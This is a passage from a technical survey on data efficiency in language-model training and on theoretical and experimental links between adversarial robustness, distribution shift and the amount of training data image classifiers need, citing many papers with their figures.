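They report their largest saving in data, 17.5-fold, for further training in mathematics. They started with Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, and used 4 billion tokens of a 73-billion-token collection. An ensemble of eight models trained on those 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the whole collection. However, the latter model used its developers' original settings. On the 4 billion tokens, better settings and repeated passes raised a single model's score from 30.6%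 to 35.8%, so a better-tuned run on all 73 billion tokens might well have reduced the saving.

Later work has further improved data efficiency on small datasets. Slowrun, a 2026 benchmark, limits training data to 100 million tokens of web text but allows almost unlimited computing power. *q0* (2026) reports that an ensemble of eight networks, each trained for 32 passes through the data, was about 10 times as data-efficient as the baseline, which was trained with nanochat, a small open-source program. The paper's new method was 12 times as data-efficient as the baseline with the same total number of passes, and 12.9 times with more. These figures can't be compared directly with Kim's 5.17 because the baselines differ.

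*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) lowered the loss further by adjusting the batch size, which is the number of examples a network processes before each update, and by dividing the text at different points on each pass. But the best result can require so many sequential updates that training takes impractically long. The experiments used at most 3 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than the largest training datasets contain. Kim's curves suggest that the savings would persist with more data, but those curves come from runs with only 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens.

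### Synthetic documents

A language model can also expand a collection by writing new documents based on it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tested plain rewordings, rewordings joined into long documents, and documents with added passages of reasoning. All three lowered the estimated limit for ensembles by at least 0.12, so they provided a benefit beyond that of ensembling. Text from a model with the same design and training data did not lower this limit, although Kim and colleagues had found that such text improves a single network.

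If the model that writes the new documents has trained on a much larger collection, it can pass on what it learned there, which makes the saving in data look larger than it is. In 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training the writing model on the same collection as the networks they were testing. It learned to produce one document from a related one, though they used an outside model to find the related pairs. They then trained networks with 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens. Adding the synthetic documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question-answering accuracy that came from having 20 times as much real text. This test is much larger than the others. Accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of text, however, so the 60% figure doesn't mean a twelvefold saving in data.

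### Artificial patterns

Some researchers train a network on data that contains no language before training it on real text. One source is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each hold a symbol. At every step, the same rule changes each cell according to its neighbours. Each grid has its own random rule, so the network must infer the rule from earlier steps instead of memorising it. Another source is long strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed. The researchers hope the network acquires a useful prior from this data, such as a tendency to track connections over long distances.

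Early results looked promising. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 164 million tokens from cellular automata lowered the perplexity of a model with 1.6 billion parameters by 5.7%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.06. With brackets instead of cellular automata, the improvement was about 2% for a model with 1 billion parameters.

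Stern and colleagues reproduced a gain of 5.4% with the automata, but it depended on the range of random values from which training began. A different range improved the ordinary model more than the one trained on automata, which closed the gap between them. When both kinds of training used the same total amount of computation, artificial patterns never led to a lower loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, repeating the text worked better than adding artificial patterns. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens didn't benefit from the patterns either.

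Artificial patterns helped when they were added to the ordinary training instead of replacing part of it, and when the models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text. By 1 billion tokens, the advantage had disappeared. The models also forgot the patterns once they began to train on text. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of real text. Artificial data may therefore provide a useful prior for a learner exposed to about as much language as a child, but there is little evidence that it reduces the data large models need.

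### Preference data and fine-tuning

After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each choice costs money, so data efficiency matters at this stage even when there is plenty of text.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) claim that their training method matched the usual one with fewer than 20,000 choices between answers instead of 200,000. They used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google language model. The usual method collects all the choices first, using answers from the starting model. Theirs updates the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices. The language model writes 16 answers to each question, and a hundred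 small networks attached to the reward model predict which answer in each pair would be chosen. The program then asks for a choice on the pair for which their predictions vary most. This avoids wasting choices on pairs such as "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" in favour of pairs such as "positive" and "neutral", which teach the model something.

The choices came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, not from people. The same reward model judged the final answers, so the experiment shows that Gemma learned that model's preferences efficiently. Real people may be less consistent. The team predicts a thousandfold saving at a million choices by extending two curves well beyond the 200,000 choices it tested. Part of the measured saving comes from updating the models as the choices arrive, which beat the usual method even without selecting informative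 pairs.

Repetition can help with fine-tuning too. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on examples of long written reasoning. With the same number of updates, many passes over a small set could give better results than a single pass over a larger one.

### Examples in training and examples in the prompt

All these reductions are in training data. In-context learning can also be data-efficient. For example, a large language model may learn an invented notation from one example in its prompt.

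The two kinds of efficiency can change separately. A developer who trains on ten times as much text may get a model that needs fewer examples in its prompt, but the training has not become more efficient. Training on cellular automata was an attempt to teach networks directly to learn from a prompt, since a network has to work out a new rule from each sequence. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so someone has to supply the notation again in each new conversation unless the developers add it to the training data.

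Someone who knows that the model will need a rare fact can therefore easily supply it in the prompt. Otherwise, the model must have learned the fact in training.

### Rare facts and concepts

A model can have a low average loss without having learned rare facts, much as a classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on waterbirds on land. Learning a fact that matters for one token in ten million barely changes the average loss.

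In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight language models with 172 to 432 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted how many sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Uganda and Kampala. They tested each model by giving it one statement for every possible answer and checking which statement it assigned the highest probability. The models scored between 26.2% and 32.7% on facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, and between 79.4% and 88.7% on more common facts.

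Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve to the chance that a model knows a fact with x mentions:

chance of a right answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^a

The exponent a is higher for models that learn facts from fewer mentions. It was 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2 model and 0.120 for the larger Llama model, the best of the eight models. On this curve, the GPT-2 model needs about 840 mentions for a 50% chance of knowing a fact, and the Llama model needs about 110. The curve is only a rough fit. It gives the Llama model a 71% chance of knowing a fact with 10,000 mentions, but the model scored 85.4% on all facts with at least 1,024 mentions.

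The counts are rough as well, because a sentence can mention Uganda and Kampala without saying that Kampala is the capital, and the program missed statements spread over two sentences. Common facts may also be easier to guess. But all eight models had the same training text, so these problems don't explain why the larger model of each design did better on rare facts. Size made no consistent difference on common facts. All eight models are tiny by current standards, and much larger ones would probably learn more rare facts from the same text.

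In 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues reported a similar pattern in image models such as CLIP. A model's accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training examples containing that concept grew tenfold. If going from 100 pictures of an unusual animal to 1,000 adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points require 9,000 more pictures.

Repeating the few documents that mention a rare fact would give a model more chances to learn it, but repetition can also make the model worse at predicting new text. When Chai and Xiong kept the number of repeated tokens the same but used fewer passages, repeating each one more often, the networks' loss on new text went up.

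## Mathematical results that link the three weaknesses

Experiments can show that two weaknesses occur in the same network, but not that one must accompany the other. To prove such links, theorists replace photographs with invented data simple enough to analyse exactly. Some of their theorems hold for every possible classifier on such data, but they apply to real networks only as far as real data resembles the invented data.

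### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task in which every input has one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class with probability p, say 95%. If the two classes are cows and camels, each weak feature averages η for a cow and −η for a camel, with a standard deviation of 1. When η is 0.03, one weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. But the average of 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time.

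Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can move a cow's weak features from an average of 0.03 to −0.03, making them look exactly like a camel's. The reliable feature keeps its sign, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under this attack, is limited:

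robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%.

The proof compares two kinds of input that no classifier can tell apart. One is an ordinary camel whose reliable feature happens to indicate "cow". The other is a cow under attack, whose reliable feature still indicates "cow" while its weak features resemble a camel's. Ordinary inputs with a wrong reliable feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a total error rate of 1% can follow that feature in at most a fifth of them. It must treat attacked inputs whose reliable feature is right the same way, so it classifies at most a fifth of those correctly. They make up 95% of attacked inputs, so they add at most 19 percentage points to its accuracy under attack. In the other 5%, every feature is wrong, and classifying those correctly would reduce ordinary accuracy even more.

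A classifier that used only the reliable feature would score 95% with or without an attack. More data would not remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the task itself creates it.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar trade-off. Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy without an attack. Adversarial training with an L∞ limit of 2/255 lowered this to 89.6%, and a limit of 8/255 lowered it to 79.6%. On handwritten digits, however, training against the weakest attack did not lower accuracy, and adversarial training raised it when there were few training examples. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models. On its fitted curve, the perturbation needed to fool a model roughly halves as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, though the models differed in many other ways.

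Accuracy and robustness conflict in the invented task because its only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. If that feature were right 99.9% of the time, the formula's limit on robust accuracy would be above 100% for a classifier with a 1% error rate, so it would not constrain the classifier. People recognise most perturbed photographs, which suggests that photographs contain robust features that are right much more than 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, and that networks may use fragile features even where good robust ones exist. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that the distances between pictures of different classes in several standard datasets were well above the usual perturbation limits, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust could exist for those datasets. The theorem explains well why ordinary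 training produces fragile networks, but it doesn't prove that a network must be fragile to classify photographs accurately.

### The data cost of robustness

Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner has to find it from a limited number of examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies how many examples this takes when the two classes form round clouds of points.

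Suppose that a picture has 3,072 values, like a small colour image in CIFAR-10. The typical cow has a value of +1 or −1 in each place, the typical camel has the opposite, and the learner knows neither. Each actual picture is the typical one plus random noise with a spread of 4 in each value, so any single value is a poor guide to the animal. The learner sees one labelled cow. To classify a new picture, it multiplies the two pictures value by value, adds up the products and answers "cow" if the sum is positive. The noise largely cancels over 3,072 values, so the learner is right more than 99.9% of the time after a single example.

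If an attacker can change every value by 0.5, the same classifier's accuracy falls to about 2%. Noise in the one example left an error in each of the 3,072 weights. The errors mostly cancel out on an ordinary picture, but the attacker can push every value in the direction that makes the errors add up. Averaging several examples shrinks the errors, and accuracy under attack rises to about 49% with three examples, 88% with five and 99.8% with ten.

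If the pictures have 16 times as many values and twice as much noise, the ordinary task stays about equally hard, and one example is still enough without an attack. Under attack, getting about half the pictures right takes 12 examples instead of three. The number needed grows by a factor of four, the square root of 16.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this growth is nearly unavoidable. With d values per picture and an attack limit of ε, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy lies between

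c · ε²√d / log d and c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are fixed constants. The square root of 3,072 is about 55. This describes how fast the requirement grows, not how many pictures a learner needs, because the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

The lower limit applies to any learner. After a few noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of the typical cow is close to zero in every value. As far as it can tell, new cows are scattered around that estimate and new camels around its opposite. If no value in the estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can shift both groups so that they are centred on zero and coincide, and any classifier will be wrong half the time. With more examples, the two estimates move further apart, until the attacker can no longer make the groups coincide.

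The attacker in this proof uses the same perturbation for every cow. The proof therefore also covers a distribution shift, in which the typical cow changes slightly between training and testing without anyone tampering with individual pictures. In this simple model, a learner with too little data is vulnerable to both small perturbations and small shifts, for the same reason. No other result here connects all three weaknesses so directly.

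The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the data, though. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed pictures whose values are all +1 or −1. A classifier can round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Rounding builds in prior knowledge of the data that the classifier would otherwise need more examples to learn. Adding a similar step to networks for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, greatly reduced the number of examples they needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

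On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on almost all its training pictures but on only 47% of the test pictures. Such a wide gap suggests that the networks of 2018, at least, had too little training data. In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the same two-cloud model, unlabelled data can make up for this shortage.

### Rules that agree on all the training data

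More data of the same kind doesn't help a model choose between two rules that agree on all of it. For example, if every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background give the same labels.

| Picture | In the training data | Answer by shape | Answer by ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel |
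| Cow on sand | No | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | No | Camel | Cow |

A million more pictures of the first two kinds would not determine whether the learner should sort by shape or by ground. It receives the same data whichever rule its developers want, so it produces the same classifier, which is wrong in one of the two cases.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general theorem. For any collection of more than two yes-or-no rules over infinitely many inputs, and any training set size, the inputs can be divided into training and test data so that a learner fails for one of the rules. With three rules, for example, at least two must agree on any given input. Some pair therefore agrees on infinitely many inputs, and a training set of any size can consist entirely of those.

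So no guarantee can cover every possible shift. A proof that a model trained on short additions will handle longer ones applies to a split by length, and the model could still fail on a different split of the same additions. But this is a worst case, since nobody chooses real test data to make a particular learner fail. Learners often generalise to new data, and the theorem implies only that they need something besides the training examples to do so.

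Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose that a preference for rules that depend on few features helps networks generalize to unfamiliar data. In their example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training picture. The data also fit a rule that swaps the two answers whenever that pixel isn't red. Nobody expects a real network to learn this rule, and a preference for few features would explain why it wouldn't, since the rule depends on an extra feature, the pixel's color.

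They prove that if the right rule uses at most k of n features, the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε is roughly

(complexity of rules on k features + k log n) / ε

Finding the right features among many takes little data. For a rule that uses k = 5 features, increasing the number of candidates n from 3,000 to 3 million raises k log n only from about 40 to 75.

The guarantee holds only if the test data resemble the training data on both the features that the right rule uses and those that the learned rule uses. All other features may change completely. The guarantee therefore covers the red pixel example but not the example of the cow on the beach. If shape and ground each count as one feature, both rules are equally simple, and a learner that picks the ground loses the guarantee when the ground changes. Experiments on simplicity bias suggest that a preference for simple rules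 may even make shortcuts more likely.

The theorem also takes the list of features as given. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1940s why this matters. Something is "grue" if it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. The green emeralds seen so far are equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that emeralds are grue. Grue seems more complicated than green only to people who already treat green and blue as basic. Networks have a similar problem, because what counts as a single feature depends on how the network represents the picture.

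Different tasks can also produce the same prompt, so a language model can't tell them apart. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. Severities of 0.31 and 0.39 out of 1 produce the same report, even if they call for different treatment. The model's best guess is the middle of the range, which leaves a typical error of about 0.03 however much data it was trained on. A more detailed description from the patient would reduce the error.

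### What invariance methods assume

Data from varied settings can help distinguish between two rules that fit the existing data equally well. For example, a single cow on sand contradicts a rule that identifies cows by the ground they stand on. Often, though, a misleading cue is only stronger in one setting than in another, and invariance methods try to exploit that difference. The best known is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced together with the coloured digits.

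With those digits, a classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in one training setting and 90% in the other, while a classifier that uses the digit should be 75% confident in both. The method looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training setting, which is true of the digit but not of colour.

This assumes that the link between the intended features and the label is the same in every setting, including those the learner hasn't seen. The developers must also know which setting each training example came from, and the training settings must differ enough to expose every misleading cue.

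Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show how demanding the last requirement is. Suppose that cows appear with grass and fences, and that the strengths of the two cues are 1 and 2 in one country and 2 and 1 in another. Their sum is 3 in both countries, so a classifier that uses the sum looks invariant. Because the sum helps to predict the label, the method selects this classifier over one that uses only the animal's shape. The sum is then misleading in a third country where grass and fences indicate that the animal is not a cow.

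Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with unlimited data from each setting, the method finds the right features only if there are more training settings than changing features. Photographs might have hundreds of changing features, and few datasets come from hundreds of clearly different settings. If the model is not linear, a classifier can look almost perfectly invariant on the training data and still misclassify nearly everything when the misleading cues reverse.

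*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) points out that no algorithm can identify the misleading features if they separate the classes perfectly in every training setting, as in the table of cows and camels. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a simple case in which invariant risk minimization does worse in new settings than ordinary training. The models in these analyses are much simpler than deep networks, but they fail because the training data are ambiguous, and a larger network would face the same ambiguity.

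### Data built in layers

A learner can also need less data if it learns intermediate concepts, at least when the data are built in layers, as letters form words and words form sentences. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates artificial data of this kind. It starts with one symbol, which serves as the class label. A rule replaces this symbol with a short sequence of symbols from the level below. Further rules replace each of those in the same way, through L levels, and the learner sees only the bottom level.

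Every symbol has m possible replacements, which work like synonyms. A hidden symbol "a", for example, might become either 000 or 101, and swapping them changes nothing higher up. A learner that treats 000 and 101 as interchangeable has in effect discovered "a".

It can discover this because synonyms occur in the same surroundings. But each rule on the path between a sequence and a distant symbol has m alternatives, which weakens the statistical link between the two and multiplies the number of examples needed by about m.

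In the 2023 experiments, deep networks trained on labels needed about m^L examples per class, far fewer than shallow ones. At that number of examples, swapping synonyms also stopped affecting the deep networks' internal features. So in this model, a network learns the task with the same amount of data that it needs to learn to ignore irrelevant changes. However, those changes replace whole sequences, unlike the tiny perturbations in adversarial examples.

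The 2023 result was experimental, and most proofs about how gradient descent learns had covered networks with only two or three layers. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn these data efficiently through training. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a similar result for residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, when they are trained one layer at a time to learn another layered model.

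Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, asked whether a different training task could reduce the data needed. Language models learn by predicting tokens, which correspond to the bottom level. Some other networks learn to predict their own internal representations, or latents, of a hidden part of the input. The table shows how the data requirements grow with the number of levels for 16 symbols per level, 16 classes and eight synonyms per symbol. It leaves out constant factors, so its figures are useful only for comparison.

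| Levels | Predicting labels | Predicting tokens | Predicting own latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66,000 | 524,000 | 8,200 |
| 6 | 4.2 million | 34 million | 8,200 |
| 8 | 268 million | 2.1 billion | 8,200 |

With v symbols per level, predicting tokens takes about v·m^(L+1) examples, because the target stays at the bottom level while each new concept is further above it. Predicting latents takes about v·m³ examples at any depth. Once the learner has grouped the synonyms on one level, it treats each group as a single symbol and looks for synonyms among sequences of these symbols. The target therefore moves up with the concept, and the distance between them doesn't grow.

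The proof covers a procedure that groups sequences by their surroundings, and it assumes, among other things, that different hidden symbols have clearly different surroundings. Korchinski and colleagues also tested data2vec, an existing method for training networks on their own latents, on four-level data. The number of examples it needed grew roughly as m to the power 2.8, close to the predicted 3. For networks of the same size that predicted tokens, the number followed the predicted power of 5. The explanation for data2vec relies partly on assumptions about its training, which the researchers supported with experiments but did not prove.

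This theory comes closest to formally linking abstraction and data efficiency. The learner groups sequences that behave alike into a concept, then uses that concept to find the next one. These steps resemble the operations that Shanahan and Mitchell describe. But the concepts apply only to new strings from the same grammar, so the theory doesn't address unfamiliar data.

The artificial grammar is also much more regular than language. Its tree always has the same shape, no sequence has two meanings, and no rule can contain itself, whereas an English clause can contain another clause. Korchinski and colleagues suggest comparing data2vec with next-token prediction by training networks of the same design on different amounts of data. If their theory holds beyond the artificial grammar, data2vec should do much better when data are scarce, and both methods should learn the same concepts when data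 are plentiful.

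## Whether repairing one weakness repairs the others

If the three weaknesses have a single cause, remedying one should ease the other two. Researchers can test this by training one network normally and another with a remedy for one weakness, then comparing the two networks on a different weakness. Most of these experiments use adversarial training, the standard remedy for sensitivity to small perturbations, and most date from 2020 to 2024.

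### Robust networks and changed backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compares ordinary ResNets with 20 adversarially trained ones, half trained with an L2 limit and half with an L∞ limit. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet, the paper divides each network's accuracy on shifted images by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was about the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains noisy and blurred images. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and settings, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones.

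The ObjectNet result is weaker than it looks, because a less accurate network can keep a smaller share of its accuracy on new pictures for that reason alone. Recht's team fitted a line for ImageNet-V2 on which a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet keeps 86% of that accuracy on the new pictures, while a model with 60% keeps 77%.

Tests that change only the background give better evidence. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from another picture of the same class or from a random picture. When same-class backgrounds were replaced with random ones, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one with strong L2 adversarial training lost 18.9%. Moayeri's team also fitted a new last layer to each network for Waterbirds. All ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained networks had a larger accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds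 on the other one than the ordinary networks did.

Moayeri and colleagues explain this with a linear model. If θ is the list of weights that the model gives its features, an attacker with limit ε can change the output by at most

ε · ‖θ‖

‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an L2 limit, and the sum of the weights' absolute values for an L∞ limit.

Suppose a shape feature and a grass feature both equal +1 for a cow in a pasture. A model with a weight of 1 on shape alone gives the cow a score of 1, as does a model with a weight of 0.5 on each feature. An attacker who can change the features by at most 0.6 in L2 norm can lower the first model's score by 0.6 but the second's by only 0.42. Using grass makes the model harder to attack because the attacker has to split a limited change between two features. But on a beach, where the grass feature equals −1, the second model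 gives the cow a score of 0.

With an L∞ limit, the attacker can change each feature by the full 0.6, so both models' scores fall by 0.6 and using grass gives no advantage. Grass does help if it varies over a wider range than shape. If grass equals +3 for a cow in a pasture, it needs a weight of only about 0.17 to contribute the same 0.5, so the attacker can lower the score by just 0.4. This fits the milder effect of L∞ training in the experiments.

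The same team showed that a shortcut can make a network more robust to small perturbations. They gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight red or green tint that partly predicted the class, and trained networks on them without adversarial training. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. This counts against the idea that the weaknesses have a single cause, since a stronger shortcut reduced one of them.

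### Learning a new task from few labels

Adversarial training seems to improve data efficiency, at least when a network is fine-tuned on a second task. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) took an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, both pre-trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned their last few layers on small samples from other datasets, without adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in percent on photographed house numbers and on CIFAR-10.

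| Labelled pictures | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, robust | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5 | 37.9 | 48.5 | 51.9 |
| 400 | 37.3 | 62.0 | 66.8 | 71.7 |
| 1,600 | 62.1 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
| 6,400 | 82.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 90.9 |
| 12,800 | 88.7 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 93.2 |

The robust network did about as well with 400 images of house numbers as the ordinary one did with 1,600. On CIFAR-10, whose images are more like ImageNet's, the robust network needed more than half as many images as the ordinary one to do about as well.

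Part of the robust network's advantage on house numbers probably comes from the layers that stayed frozen. With 12,800 pictures, a network trained from scratch scored 92.4%, more than the ordinary pre-trained one, so the frozen layers seem to have lowered the ordinary network's score. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared frozen and fully fine-tuned networks on 12 datasets but did not vary the number of labels. Robust networks matched or beat ordinary ones in both cases. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the robust network led by 81.2% to 60.1% when only a new last layer was trained, but by only 89.2% to 86.2% after full fine-tuning.

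Picture size matters too. Salman and colleagues found that strongly robust networks did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures are tiny, while networks with much weaker adversarial training did best on most other datasets. When the team shrank all the pictures to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, the results on the other datasets followed almost exactly the same pattern as on CIFAR. Robust networks seem to rely on coarse patterns that remain visible in a blurry picture. All six of Utrera's main datasets consist of small pictures, so the savings may well be smaller on detailed photographs.

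Utrera's team also estimated which of 3,200 CIFAR-10 training pictures most influenced each network's answer for a test picture. The most influential picture belonged to the same class as the test picture 78.6% of the time for the robust network, compared with 55.1% for the ordinary network. For a test picture of a blue car, for example, it was another blue car in the robust network and a red truck in the ordinary one.

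The robust network is still not more data-efficient overall. Both networks trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, but the ordinary one reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet and the robust one only 57.9%. If Springer and colleagues are right that many non-robust features are fragments of meaningful patterns, adversarial training may reduce accuracy partly because it discards real information about the object. However, it can be combined with pre-training on more data. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) reports that adding ImageNet pictures labelled by another model further raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, with diminishing returns.

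### More pictures for adversarial training

In the simple model that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, a learner can need more data to be robust than to be accurate. Experiments with CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled pictures and added them to the dataset's 50,000 training pictures. Adversarial training on the larger set raised robust accuracy more than five percentage points above the previous best.

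Later teams generated the extra pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the benefit of data also depends on picture quality. Their best network, which set the 74% record, used 300 million different generated pictures, 6,000 times as many as are in CIFAR-10's training set. A network trained on generated pictures alone scored only about two percentage points lower.

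The programs that generated these pictures had learned from CIFAR-10, so adversarial training on the original 50,000 pictures had left some of the information in those pictures unused. The robust networks are short of data partly because they don't make full use of the data they have.

According to the fitted formula, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect pictures. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the record network, and would take 25,000 high-end graphics processors about 3,000 years. The formula is being extrapolated so far that the estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor.

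The evidence on human performance is limited. Only three people, all members of the research team, classified the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled the network. The human estimate of about 90% assumes that they would have got the other 7,371 right. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people, which favours people in the comparison. When Bartoldson and colleagues left out the 727 pictures they judged invalid, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

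Progress since then has been slow. Later in 2024, Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised the record to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in the features of an already trained network. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) lists two other methods from 2024 that reached about 73% without extra real pictures and were about 90% accurate on unaltered pictures.

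### Pre-trained models

Extra data improved robustness much less without adversarial training. Pre-training reduces the number of labels a network needs and, in CLIP's case, helped with natural shifts. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that nearly all those without special training for robustness fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), eight pre-trained networks scored 91% to 95% on normal CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 25% to 29% on average under attack.

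Learning from very few pictures doesn't bring robustness either. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a small set of artificial pictures. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) tested networks trained on 1 to 50 such pictures per class. The best got about 70% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures right. For one distillation method, accuracy under one attack was 4.24% when networks trained on a single picture per class and 0.10% when they trained on 50. This is only a limited test of data efficiency, because making the artificial pictures requires the full training set.

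There is less evidence on language models. In 2024, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found that among language models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were only modestly and unreliably better at resisting them. Training against attacks, called adversarial training, improved resistance with much less computing power than increasing model size did. The models differed mainly in size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data.

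### Shape preference as a possible cause

A network's preference for texture might have explained several failures at once, since both blur and tiny perturbations disturb fine detail more than overall shape. In 2018, Geirhos's team found that adding restyled pictures to ImageNet strengthened a network's preference for shape and made it more accurate on noisy and blurred pictures. They attributed the gain in accuracy to the stronger preference for shape.

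In 2021, Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues tested whether relying on shape makes networks robust by training them on different combinations of natural pictures, outlines and restyled pictures. Networks became highly robust to noise and blur only when their training included restyled pictures, and those that relied more on shape were not reliably more robust. The team concluded that the variety of styles had made the networks robust, and that their reliance on shape was a by-product.

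Small perturbations give a similar result. Utrera and colleagues attacked three ResNet-50 networks, none of them adversarially trained. At the smaller of two limits on perturbation size, accuracy was 52.1% for the network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 53.9% for one trained on both ordinary and restyled pictures, and 39.6% for one trained only on restyled pictures. At twice that limit, the figures were 34.7%, 38.5% and 25.5%. If a preference for shape made networks robust, the network trained only on restyled pictures should have done best. It may have done badly partly because it wasn't trained on ordinary pictures. The attack took only three steps, so the small gain from training on both kinds might disappear under AutoAttack, which is stronger.

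Adversarial training does, however, make networks less dependent on texture. Without training on restyled pictures, Utrera's robust network classified 20.1% of them correctly, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary network. Together with the results on backgrounds, this suggests that adversarial training helps with shifts that disturb fine texture and hurts with shifts that change the setting. Failures under distribution shift may therefore have more than one cause and need more than one fix.

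The table covers each pair of weaknesses in both directions. The answer in the last row is unclear because Salman's team found only that networks trained on restyled pictures adapted to new tasks less well than adversarially trained ones. That doesn't show whether making a network resist shifts in its data reduces the amount of data it needs.

| Weakness treated | Weakness measured | Does the repair carry over? |
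|---|---|---|
| Small perturbations | Distribution shift | No for new backgrounds, partly for restyled pictures |
| Small perturbations | Need for data | Yes for new tasks with few labels, no for the original task |
| Need for data, by adding pictures or pre-training | Small perturbations | Yes with adversarial training, hardly at all without it |
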